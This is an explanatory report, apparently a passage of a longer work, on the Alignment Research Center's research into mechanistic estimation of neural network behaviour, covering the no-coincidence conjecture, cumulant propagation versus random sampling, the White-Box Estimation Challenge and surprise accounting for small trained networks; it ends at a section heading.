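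In 2025, Neyman turned a special case of the principle into a precise conjecture, which Wu describes in his thesis. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which pass a string of 3n bits through layers of gates. Each gate replaces three bits with three others in a way that can be undone. A random circuit with enough layers behaves much like a random rearrangement of all possible strings.

The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. If the outputs were random, about 1,000 of these inputs would therefore break the pattern. The chance that none does is roughly exp(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that produces it.

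The conjecture is that a fast program V can check explanations of this structure. V receives a circuit and a piece of advice, π, whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. It must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, there is some advice that leads V to accept the circuit.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits with n layers, no advice leads V to accept.

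The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has the property, since V may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture has to allow these errors because it would otherwise imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Neyman chose reversible circuits because random circuits made of ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates usually give the same output for every input.

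Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be impossible to find in practice. Someone could build a circuit with the property and then use a cryptographic technique called obfuscation to hide how they built it. Wu therefore doubts that a fast algorithm could find explanations for every circuit people can build. Neural networks may be easier because their developers can observe all of training. ARC researchers hope to develop the explanation during training, adding to it as each step changes the network's weights.

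David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the no-coincidence principle dubious even within mathematics, though he accepts that it might be true. He is more worried about the plan to create a formal language for heuristic arguments. Mathematicians have long used such arguments without developing one, and he thinks doing so would be revolutionary. In his view, ARC's attempts have not got very far, and by the time he wrote, the organisation had prioritised this work below more direct research on neural networks. The failed attempt to formalise unpredictable errors supports his concern about the language but doesn't count directly against the principle, because explanations could exist even if nobody has found a general way to combine them.

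Neyman's conjecture appears to remain open. ARC has said that a refutation could make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and lead it to change direction. Its researchers have also changed their idea of what advice should do. By 2026 they wanted a single explanation, roughly as large as the network itself, that would improve the answers to most questions about the network, rather than the separate set of arguments for each question that they had previously sought. They also wanted estimators that become more accurate with more computing time. A network with random weights should have no special structure to point out, so the estimator should work on it without advice.

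## Comparing an explanation's estimate with random sampling

A mechanistic estimate can look close to the truth and still be less accurate than random sampling, which requires no understanding of the model. Wu's estimates for noisy copies of the largest-of-ten network were about 2.5 percentage points too high. Running each network on 400 random inputs and averaging the results would have been as accurate. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its main test whether a mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC researchers acknowledge that until then they had no particular standard for calling an estimate good enough.

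### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do as well. In a first version, every architecture M has an estimator G, and for any parameters θ there is some advice π that lets G meet three conditions at every tolerance ε:

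- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where M_θ is the network with parameters θ.
- It is mechanistic.

The advice can be no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ. One reason for the limit is that ARC hopes to learn the advice alongside the weights. The other is that its researchers think it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its own size could hold.

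This version has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so the advice could just be that number. To close the loophole, the researchers gave the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a random context, and the advice cannot depend on which context comes up. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to write down. The condition on the error becomes

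E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The condition averages over contexts because no estimator could be expected to succeed on every one. A context might be a program that the network runs, and advice written beforehand cannot explain the structure of every possible program.

Random sampling already meets the limits on time and error, so the principle would be trivial if it did not also require G to be mechanistic. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, so mathematicians cannot yet prove or refute the principle as a whole, but researchers can test particular algorithms against sampling.

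### What a mechanistic estimator may infer

In the earlier example, a network returns 1 on a hundred test inputs. Sampling estimates its average output as 1, while a mechanistic estimator revises its guess only for those hundred inputs. If the inputs are n-bit strings and a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, the mechanistic estimate becomes 100/2ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the estimator cannot return 1 without that explanation.

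In that case the mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example from number theory where the same caution about generalizing from a sample helps. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores are unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1. It therefore expects the unchecked scores to add up to zero and gives 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows. Nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated in the required sense, but ARC claims that if they are not, someone could explain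 why and add the explanation as advice.

The ban on extrapolation also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. A component, like a whole model, might behave well only on the inputs tested so far.

### Finding structure and computing the rest

The Alignment Research Center argues that such a restricted method could compete with sampling, even though random samples are nearly always representative. Its argument applies the no-coincidence principle. If a difference is too large to be due to chance, there is a reason for it, and advice can contain that reason.

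A circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits and one output bit might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a simple calculation gives 50 per cent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The error may arise because different gates use the same input. For instance, the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. Treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the advice includes the fact that both brackets depend on x₂, the estimator can correct the mistake without running the circuit.

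Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of the 1,024 ways to set them. There is no reason why the number is 502 instead of 512, so the advice should contain only the structural fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator then runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings and gets the exact answer, with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs to detect the difference between 502 and 512.

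If the budget allows only m of the 1,024 runs, the estimator checks m settings and counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Treating the outputs as coin flips, its expected squared error is

(1,024 − m) / (4 × 1,024²),

compared with 1/(4m) for sampling. With 512 runs these are 1/8,192 and 1/2,048, so the estimator's error is a quarter of sampling's. This is a real improvement but not a dramatic one, and it explains why the general principle promises only to match sampling. Where a behaviour depends on many effectively random details, both methods have to work through them.

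Using a network's structure can produce much larger gains. In another ARC example, a catastrophe detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million for all three.

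The gain depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The calculation also isn't fully mechanistic, since it estimates each condition's probability by sampling. ARC expects that understanding the conditions themselves would reduce the work further.

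In this example, an estimator that always answers zero would easily meet the principle's limit on error. With a million runs, the limit on squared error is about 10⁻¹⁸/10⁶ = 10⁻²⁴, while always answering zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a lock that opens on a single combination, where guessing that it never opens is already extremely accurate. An estimator therefore has to do better than match sampling in this sense to be useful for rare events.

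ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network, including those with little structure, would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Nobody has proved this. Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold, because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

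### Following cumulants through a network

The strongest results so far come from *cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It extends the covariance propagation described earlier to cumulants of higher order. A first-order cumulant, written κ[X], is a mean, and a second-order one, κ[X, Y], is a covariance, or a variance if X and Y are the same. The third-order cumulant κ[X, Y, Z] is whatever the lower orders leave out of the average product:

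E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z].

Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one term for every way of dividing the variables into groups. For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. The means and covariances are all zero, so they don't show that the variables are related, but the third-order cumulant is 1 because XYZ is always 1. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these cumulants measure how far the activations are from normal.

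The algorithm of Wu and colleagues tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the inputs, which are independent standard normal variables. Each has a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At a matrix multiplication, it applies the weights once for each variable in the cumulant. For the third order, κ[Z_a, Z_b, Z_c] is the sum of W_ai W_bj W_ck κ[X_i, X_j, X_k] over all i, j and k. This adds no error.
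3. At an activation function such as ReLU, it approximates the function by a sum of polynomials. The approximation is closest where a normal variable with the neuron's estimated mean and variance usually falls. A formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs, and the program drops the smaller terms. This is where errors arise.
4. It repeats these steps for every layer and returns the estimated means of the outputs.

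The tiny network from the discussion of covariance propagation shows what an extra order can add. Its last neuron receives −|x| and always outputs 0, but covariance propagation estimates an average of 0.026. If the neuron's input has mean m, standard deviation s and third-order cumulant κ₃, the corrected estimate is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s) − κ₃ m φ(m/s) / (6s³).

Here κ₃ is −0.218, and the new term lowers the estimate to 0.004. The fourth-order term raises it to 0.007. Adding higher-order terms does not always improve the estimate in a network this narrow. Wu and colleagues also found that raising K can make estimates worse at small widths.

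A straightforward version of the algorithm also fails on wide networks. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256. The formula for the next layer contains powers of this covariance, and the fourth power is only 1/65,536, so dropping it loses little. But a neuron's covariance with itself is about 1, so its powers don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore handle terms with repeated neurons separately and more exactly. When K is odd, they also track a single number that summarises the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

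The cumulants are also difficult to store, because at width 256 there are 256³, or about 17 million, of the third order and more than four billion of the fourth. The researchers found a way to represent the highest-order cumulants as a set of smaller factors, which reduces the computation by a factor proportional to n without changing the result.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues applied the algorithm to MLPs whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, as they are before training begins. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average outputs. The researchers then averaged its squared error over many such networks.

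Two proven results compare the algorithms with sampling for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs multiplies by n × n matrices. The basic algorithm takes time of the same order. The factored version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of order n, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the width n grows. The theorem leaves out constants, so it guarantees that the factored version is faster than sampling at some width but does not specify which.

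The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The factored algorithm tracked cumulants up to order K, with K ranging from 1 to 4. Each network's average over about 17 billion random inputs served as the true average. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the algorithm's squared error was roughly 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

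Depth is thus the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If they are right, the method's accuracy depends on a network's depth relative to its width. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows without limit or when a narrow network has to be estimated very precisely.

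The method also saves only arithmetic operations so far, not time. The Alignment Research Center reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. The researchers also excluded from the operation count repeated calculations that a better program would avoid. Neither point undermines the theorem, but for now the method has little practical use as a replacement for sampling.

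The estimates can be used for training. They change smoothly with the weights, so a program can adjust the weights to reduce an estimated loss, just as ordinary training reduces a measured one. Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16 without running either network on any input. The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights moved away from their random starting values.

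### Half-spaces and random products

ARC's first problem of this kind was to estimate, given k random vectors in n dimensions, the probability that another random vector x makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. Each vector excludes half the possible directions for x, so treating the conditions as independent gives 1/2ᵏ. The problem is equivalent to asking how often a single ReLU layer outputs only zeros.

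The Alignment Research Center's solution starts with the constant 1 and adds the conditions one at a time. For each condition, it multiplies by a function that is 1 if x meets the condition and 0 otherwise, then replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree. After the last condition, it returns the polynomial's exact average.

One can do this by hand with two vectors and polynomials of degree 1. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, the method gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), while the true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 0.1, a typical overlap between random vectors in 100 dimensions, the method gives 0.26592 and the true probability is 0.26594. Assuming independence gives 0.25.

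To match the budget of N samples, the method uses polynomials of the largest degree d for which nᵈ is at most N, where n is the number of dimensions. A million samples in 100 dimensions therefore correspond to degree 3. Fitting the polynomials in the obvious way would take time proportional to N², so the researchers had to find a faster way to fit them to keep pace with sampling.

The same approach works for other random products, such as the probability that a random assignment satisfies a logical formula made of random clauses, or the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since described these as relatively general methods for problems that can be written as the expected value of a random product. But the methods depend on symmetry. By late 2025, ARC had no general solution for vectors that favoured some directions over others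 or were chosen by a learning algorithm.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms. The contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, asks for programs that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses. This share has a minimum value, so inaccurate programs gain little from using very little compute. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling.

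The organisers changed the networks between rounds, making them four times as deep in Phase 1 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), then wider and half as deep in Phase 2 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). In every round, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of a network. The last column of the table shows how the conjectured error of third-order cumulant propagation would vary, leaving out the constant.

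| Round | Width | Hidden layers | (Layers ÷ width)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1 in 512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1 in 262,144 |

Sampling won Phase 1, at least on the public leaderboard. The organisers found that the best methods tended to be variations of it, and they made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. A participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the contestants' reports with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Many of the strongest published entries replaced random inputs with about 66,000 evenly spaced directions, and saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never became active. The best method without sampling, from Team Puffi, reduced the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77 per cent, but was still about eight times less accurate than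 the evenly spaced inputs.

The same team's leading entry combined analysis with sampling. It estimated the activations at the ninth layer analytically, compared them with the averages from its chosen inputs, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced the error by about 18 per cent, so the analysis provided information that the samples lacked, even in networks too deep for it to beat sampling on its own.

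In Phase 2 the order seems to have reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant estimator that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. 504aldo, a one-person team, was about tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo had to find approximations that fit within it. One roughly halved the error by replacing most of the fourth-order information with the covariances multiplied by a single number per layer. 504aldo fitted those numbers to eight public networks and does not know why the relationship holds. This approximation is borderline by ARC's standards because it assumes that new random networks will resemble those eight.

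The account is the participant's own, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code and the findings log behind it. It doesn't explain the leaders' methods, because 504aldo could not work out how they got better scores with less computation. The final rankings also depend on new networks that contestants have not seen. AIcrowd set the Phase 2 deadline for 17 October 2026, and as of early October the final results for both phases appear to be pending. The evidence so far agrees with the theory that cumulant methods do well when networks are wide relative to their depth and badly otherwise.

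### Building an explanation during training

Unlike these random problems, a trained network needs advice, but knowing that good advice exists is of little use if nobody can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has another version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain".

In this version, a training algorithm T turns random numbers s, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training data, into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same random numbers and produces the advice π. E may take at most a constant multiple of the time that T takes. The estimator must match sampling on average over both the random numbers and the contexts. This is a precise version of ARC's hope of developing the explanation during training. If E took as long as training, it would double the total computing time, which ARC's researchers would consider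 a small increase.

Watching training can reveal facts about a network that can't be recovered from its finished weights. Suppose T tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. That output is unusual by chance, so it has no structural explanation. E can observe the search and report it in the advice, but the estimator can't quickly check the report. ARC accepts that the estimator will sometimes have to rely on the advice without checking it.

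ARC has reported detailed progress on only one case, a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights stay random and ordinary training sets only the output weights. Its researchers do not expect standard cumulant propagation to work even here, because training can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. Instead, they approximate the network by a polynomial in its inputs and put the coefficients in the advice. They believe an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. The cumulants of the output are then an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, the researchers had a partial solution in 2025 and were unsure whether the finished algorithm would be faster than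 sampling in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has only a general plan for deeper networks. It suggests that advice might describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights would be a typical random draw. An estimator could then treat whatever the description leaves out as random, as it does for an untrained network. ARC's researchers doubt that this works exactly as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights and then used the result, the relevant structure might lie in the scrambled values and not in the weights. In 2026 an ARC researcher admitted that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

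### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the advice after each training step. This is a reasonable plan, but the base case is often the easy part of an induction and provides no evidence for the inductive step. The results on random networks test whether an estimator can carry a description of the activations through many layers. None of them involves an explanation, so they don't test whether anyone can find one, write it down compactly or use it.

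The results might also not carry over to trained networks because the theorem concerns the average error over random weights. A network on which the algorithm fails badly barely affects that average if its weights almost never occur by chance, and training produces such weights. For example, a trained network might contain a neuron that is active exactly when an odd number of ten other neurons are active. If those ten are independent and each is active half the time, any ten of the eleven neurons are also independent. Unlike sampling, the algorithm would need an eleventh-order cumulant to detect the connection, and a single cumulant of that order would be negligible in a wide random network.

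Two results show that mechanistic estimates can stay useful while a network's weights change. Wu and colleagues note that in 2022 Kirsten Fischer and others used a related method to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. That method tracked only means and covariances, with separate statistics for each kind of digit. The student network in the distillation experiment also learned from mechanistic estimates alone. But neither result shows a mechanistic estimator matching sampling on a fully trained network, which ARC describes as challenging even for tiny models.

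Random recurrent networks could be a more informative test. They apply the same weights at every step, so errors that would be unrelated in an ordinary MLP can reinforce each other, and interesting structure is much more likely to arise by chance. An estimator for them would probably have to look for structure without being given any. The Alignment Research Center thinks solving this case might be major progress towards the general principle. The researcher who admitted the lack of a fully understood problem wants good toy examples for trained networks next, and says that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

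## Measuring how much an explanation leaves unexplained

An estimate can be accurate and still leave a network's behaviour unexplained. Someone who guessed that the ten-weight network is always right would be off by less than 1 in 10,000 without having explained anything. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second measure, *surprise accounting*. It counts how much of a behaviour would still look like a coincidence to someone who knew the explanation, then adds every coincidence within the explanation itself.

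### Counting surprise in bits

In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 and carry 10 bits, while an event that was certain to happen carries none. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation,

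and a lower score is better. The surprise of the explanation depends on how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason. One can also think of this as the number of free parameters, meaning details that could have been otherwise. The surprise of the behaviour depends on how likely it was to happen by chance, for someone who already accepts the explanation. These two quantities play the same roles as the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but because both are in bits, one can add them up.

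Counting the explanation's length in the total prevents an obvious form of cheating, which is to "explain" a network's answers by listing them all. The list leaves nothing surprising about the answers, but each entry adds as many bits as it saves, so the total doesn't fall.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which use the same inputs and have the same layout. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and another gate combines those. A final gate combines the two halves. Any wire leading into a gate may have a NOT gate, which reverses its value. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs anyone tries.

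Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have produced either answer, so we need 0 bits for the explanation and 256 bits to specify the behaviour. This calculation treats the outputs as 256 separate coin flips, which is another use of the presumption of independence.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing this adds 1 bit, because the gate could equally well have been an AND. Each TRUE output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, so the 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

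The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half corresponds to one in the bottom half, which gives 15 pairs, including the two wires that enter the final gate. In each of the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation's total to 16 bits.

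Because of this pattern, corresponding wires tend to have opposite values. The input wires always do, so their correlation is −1. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates yet, so the calculation treats them as random. If one gate of a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are still always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs are uncorrelated on average, because two ANDs are never both TRUE and two ORs are both TRUE half the time, which averages to a quarter, the same as for unrelated wires. The correlation therefore halves at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of a TRUE output from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The behaviour now carries 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

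The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noticing this adds 7 bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so swapping the gates and negating the inputs turns a circuit into its negation. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, which makes the output of the OR gate TRUE. The behaviour is no longer surprising at all, and the total is 23 bits.

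| Patterns noticed so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

On its own, the pattern of NOT gates barely helps, since it takes 15 bits to describe and removes about 15.08 bits of surprise. But De Morgan's laws apply only if the inputs are reversed as well as the gates. Someone who noticed the swapped gates first, while treating the NOT gates as random, would add 7 bits to the explanation and still expect a TRUE output three-quarters of the time, so their total would rise to 114.25 bits. Once the pattern of NOT gates is known, the same 7 bits remove all the remaining surprise.

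This could make it harder to automate the search for explanations. The Alignment Research Center suggests starting with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, such as a label of "same" or "different" for each pair of wires. Gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights, would then adjust these parameters to minimise the total surprise. For a realistic network, the parameters might belong to a statistical model of its activations. But in the Boolean circuit, a search that tried one pattern at a time would find almost no sign that the NOT gates were worth pursuing.

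### When nothing is left to explain

A total of 23 bits is far below 256, but a much better explanation may still exist. One test is to compare the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, which ARC calls bits of optimisation. Choosing the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A search of that size can be expected to find a coincidence of about one in a thousand, but not one in a million. If a circuit found this way still seems like a one-in-a-million coincidence, it probably has some structure that nobody has noticed.

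This leads to ARC's criterion of *full understanding*, which is that the total surprise of the explanation should be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. The Boolean circuit roughly meets it. Its designer chose the top half at random, negated a copy to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR gate. This fixed the type of 7 gates and the presence or absence of 14 NOT gates in the bottom half, as well as the final gate and its connections. Together, these choices amount to about 23 bits of selection.

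The construction is slightly redundant, which is the one case in which the designer thought there could be further structure to exploit. The bottom half does not have to be the exact negation of the top. For example, "(A or B) or ((not A) or (not B))" is also always TRUE, although both inner gates are ORs. For each of the seven pairs of gates, only one of the four possible combinations breaks the argument (two ANDs or two ORs, depending on the NOT gates that follow). Checking that this combination doesn't occur is enough, and takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per pair instead of 1, which reduces the total to about 19 bits. An explanation that meets the criterion may therefore still use more bits than necessary, if the designer or training algorithm imposed more structure than the behaviour required.

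The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but full understanding does not require a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC's researchers would not expect anyone to do better than treating its output as random. That explanation could be complete even though the outputs remained unpredictable.

The same accounting helps decide whether a lookup table is a valid explanation of memorised facts. Suppose a model has learned which of eight offices each of 1,000 employees works in. A random guess has a 1/8 chance of being right, so each correct answer carries 3 bits, and all 1,000 carry 3,000 bits. An explanation that lists where each answer is stored in the weights takes about 3,000 bits and leaves no surprise. If the company assigned its offices at random, the table is good enough, because there is probably no shorter explanation and training had to fix about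 3,000 bits to get every answer right.

But suppose there are 20 departments, everyone in a department works in the same office, and the model uses an employee's department to answer. An explanation based on departments needs only about 20 × 3 = 60 bits for the offices, plus the bits needed to show that the model relies on departments. The table would still account for every answer, but its much higher total would show that it leaves out how the model generalises.

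### The arbitrary choice of a reference class

Surprise accounting resembles the *minimum description length* principle, a statistical rule for choosing between theories. The rule favours the theory that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the theory. The Alignment Research Center also compares its score to the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model both for having many parameters and for fitting the data badly.

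The minimum description length principle has a different purpose, though. If the data are the 256 inputs of the Boolean circuit, each paired with the answer TRUE, the principle selects the simplest circuit that fits them. That would be one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or "A or (not A)" if it has to be made of gates. This circuit summarizes the data well, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves the same way. A heuristic explanation has to take the original circuit as given and explain why it always outputs TRUE.

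Readers of ARC's post objected that a bit count depends on a *reference class*, meaning the set of alternatives that someone considers possible and how likely they think each one is. This objection applies to both methods. The final OR gate adds 1 bit only if the alternatives are AND and OR, and both are equally likely. Suppose each gate could also have been an exclusive or (XOR), with all three equally likely. Then the final OR gate adds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and each swapped pair adds log₂(9/2), or 2.17 bits, because only two of the nine combinations pair an AND with an OR. The total for the same explanation of the same circuit rises from 23 bits to about 32.

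ARC's researchers conceded that their choice of class was somewhat arbitrary. They described this as an obstacle to making heuristic explanations and surprise accounting precise, and said they had not solved the core problem. They hoped to allow explanations that combine several classes instead of requiring a single standard one, and perhaps also explanations that rest on a subjective sense of what is likely and do not match any precise probability distribution.

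The objection damages the bit count itself more than the criterion of full understanding. If gates can be XORs, the selection needed to produce the circuit also rises by about 9 bits, so the comparison does not change. This works because the designer recorded how the circuit was made, and one can measure the selection and the explanation against the same class. Nobody has an equally clear way to count the bits of optimisation in a trained network. The bits needed to store the weights give an upper limit, but it may be far too high.

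### Networks with 10 and 32 weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied surprise accounting to trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers they released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are grouped by task into four families. ARC argues that interpretability researchers who hope for complete explanations have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers fully understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

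The family they have studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network reads the numbers x₀, x₁ and so on one at a time and updates a list of hidden neurons, h, using the same weights at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ).

After the last number, the network multiplies the hidden neurons by another matrix to give each position a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd weights. That is 10 weights for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

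For the ten-weight network, the error rate of 1 in 13,000 came from comparing the coefficients a₀ and a₁ of the two inputs in each of six wedge-shaped regions. Rescaling the neurons costs nothing, since one can do it for any network of this design. The remaining costs come from these checks:

- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
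- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in each of four regions, costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions, to within one part in 2¹¹, costs 11 bits per region, or 22 bits.

The explanation therefore costs about 40 bits. It predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the surprise that remains is close to zero.

ARC's researchers think 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, because the network could hardly have become so accurate unless training had made a₀ and a₁ almost equal. They are therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. Their judgement is reasonable, but both figures are approximate. Counting 11 bits for near-equality assumes that a random network would have a 1 in 2¹¹ chance of such a close match, and that chance depends on the reference class. Nobody has measured the optimisation directly.

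Checking every region would not count as full understanding for a much deeper network, because each check adds to the explanation's surprise and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. If each of its 432 weights takes up 32 bits, the largest of these three networks was selected with at most 13,824 bits of optimisation. An explanation that checked one yes-or-no fact per region would exceed this limit with more than 13,824 regions.

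The network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5 per cent of the time, is already too deep for this approach to be satisfactory. The researchers used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to cover several cases with a single calculation, which reduced both the computation and the surprise of the explanation. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which relied on different symmetries and needed different amounts of computation. On copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, the estimates were roughly as efficient as random sampling.

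The researchers believe that, by the standard of surprise accounting, they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one. Their analysis also helped them design a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time. A hand-built network is good evidence that someone has found a method that solves the task, but the trained network may use a cruder version of that method, and an explanation has to account for the trained network's failures too.

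### A partly understood network with 432 weights

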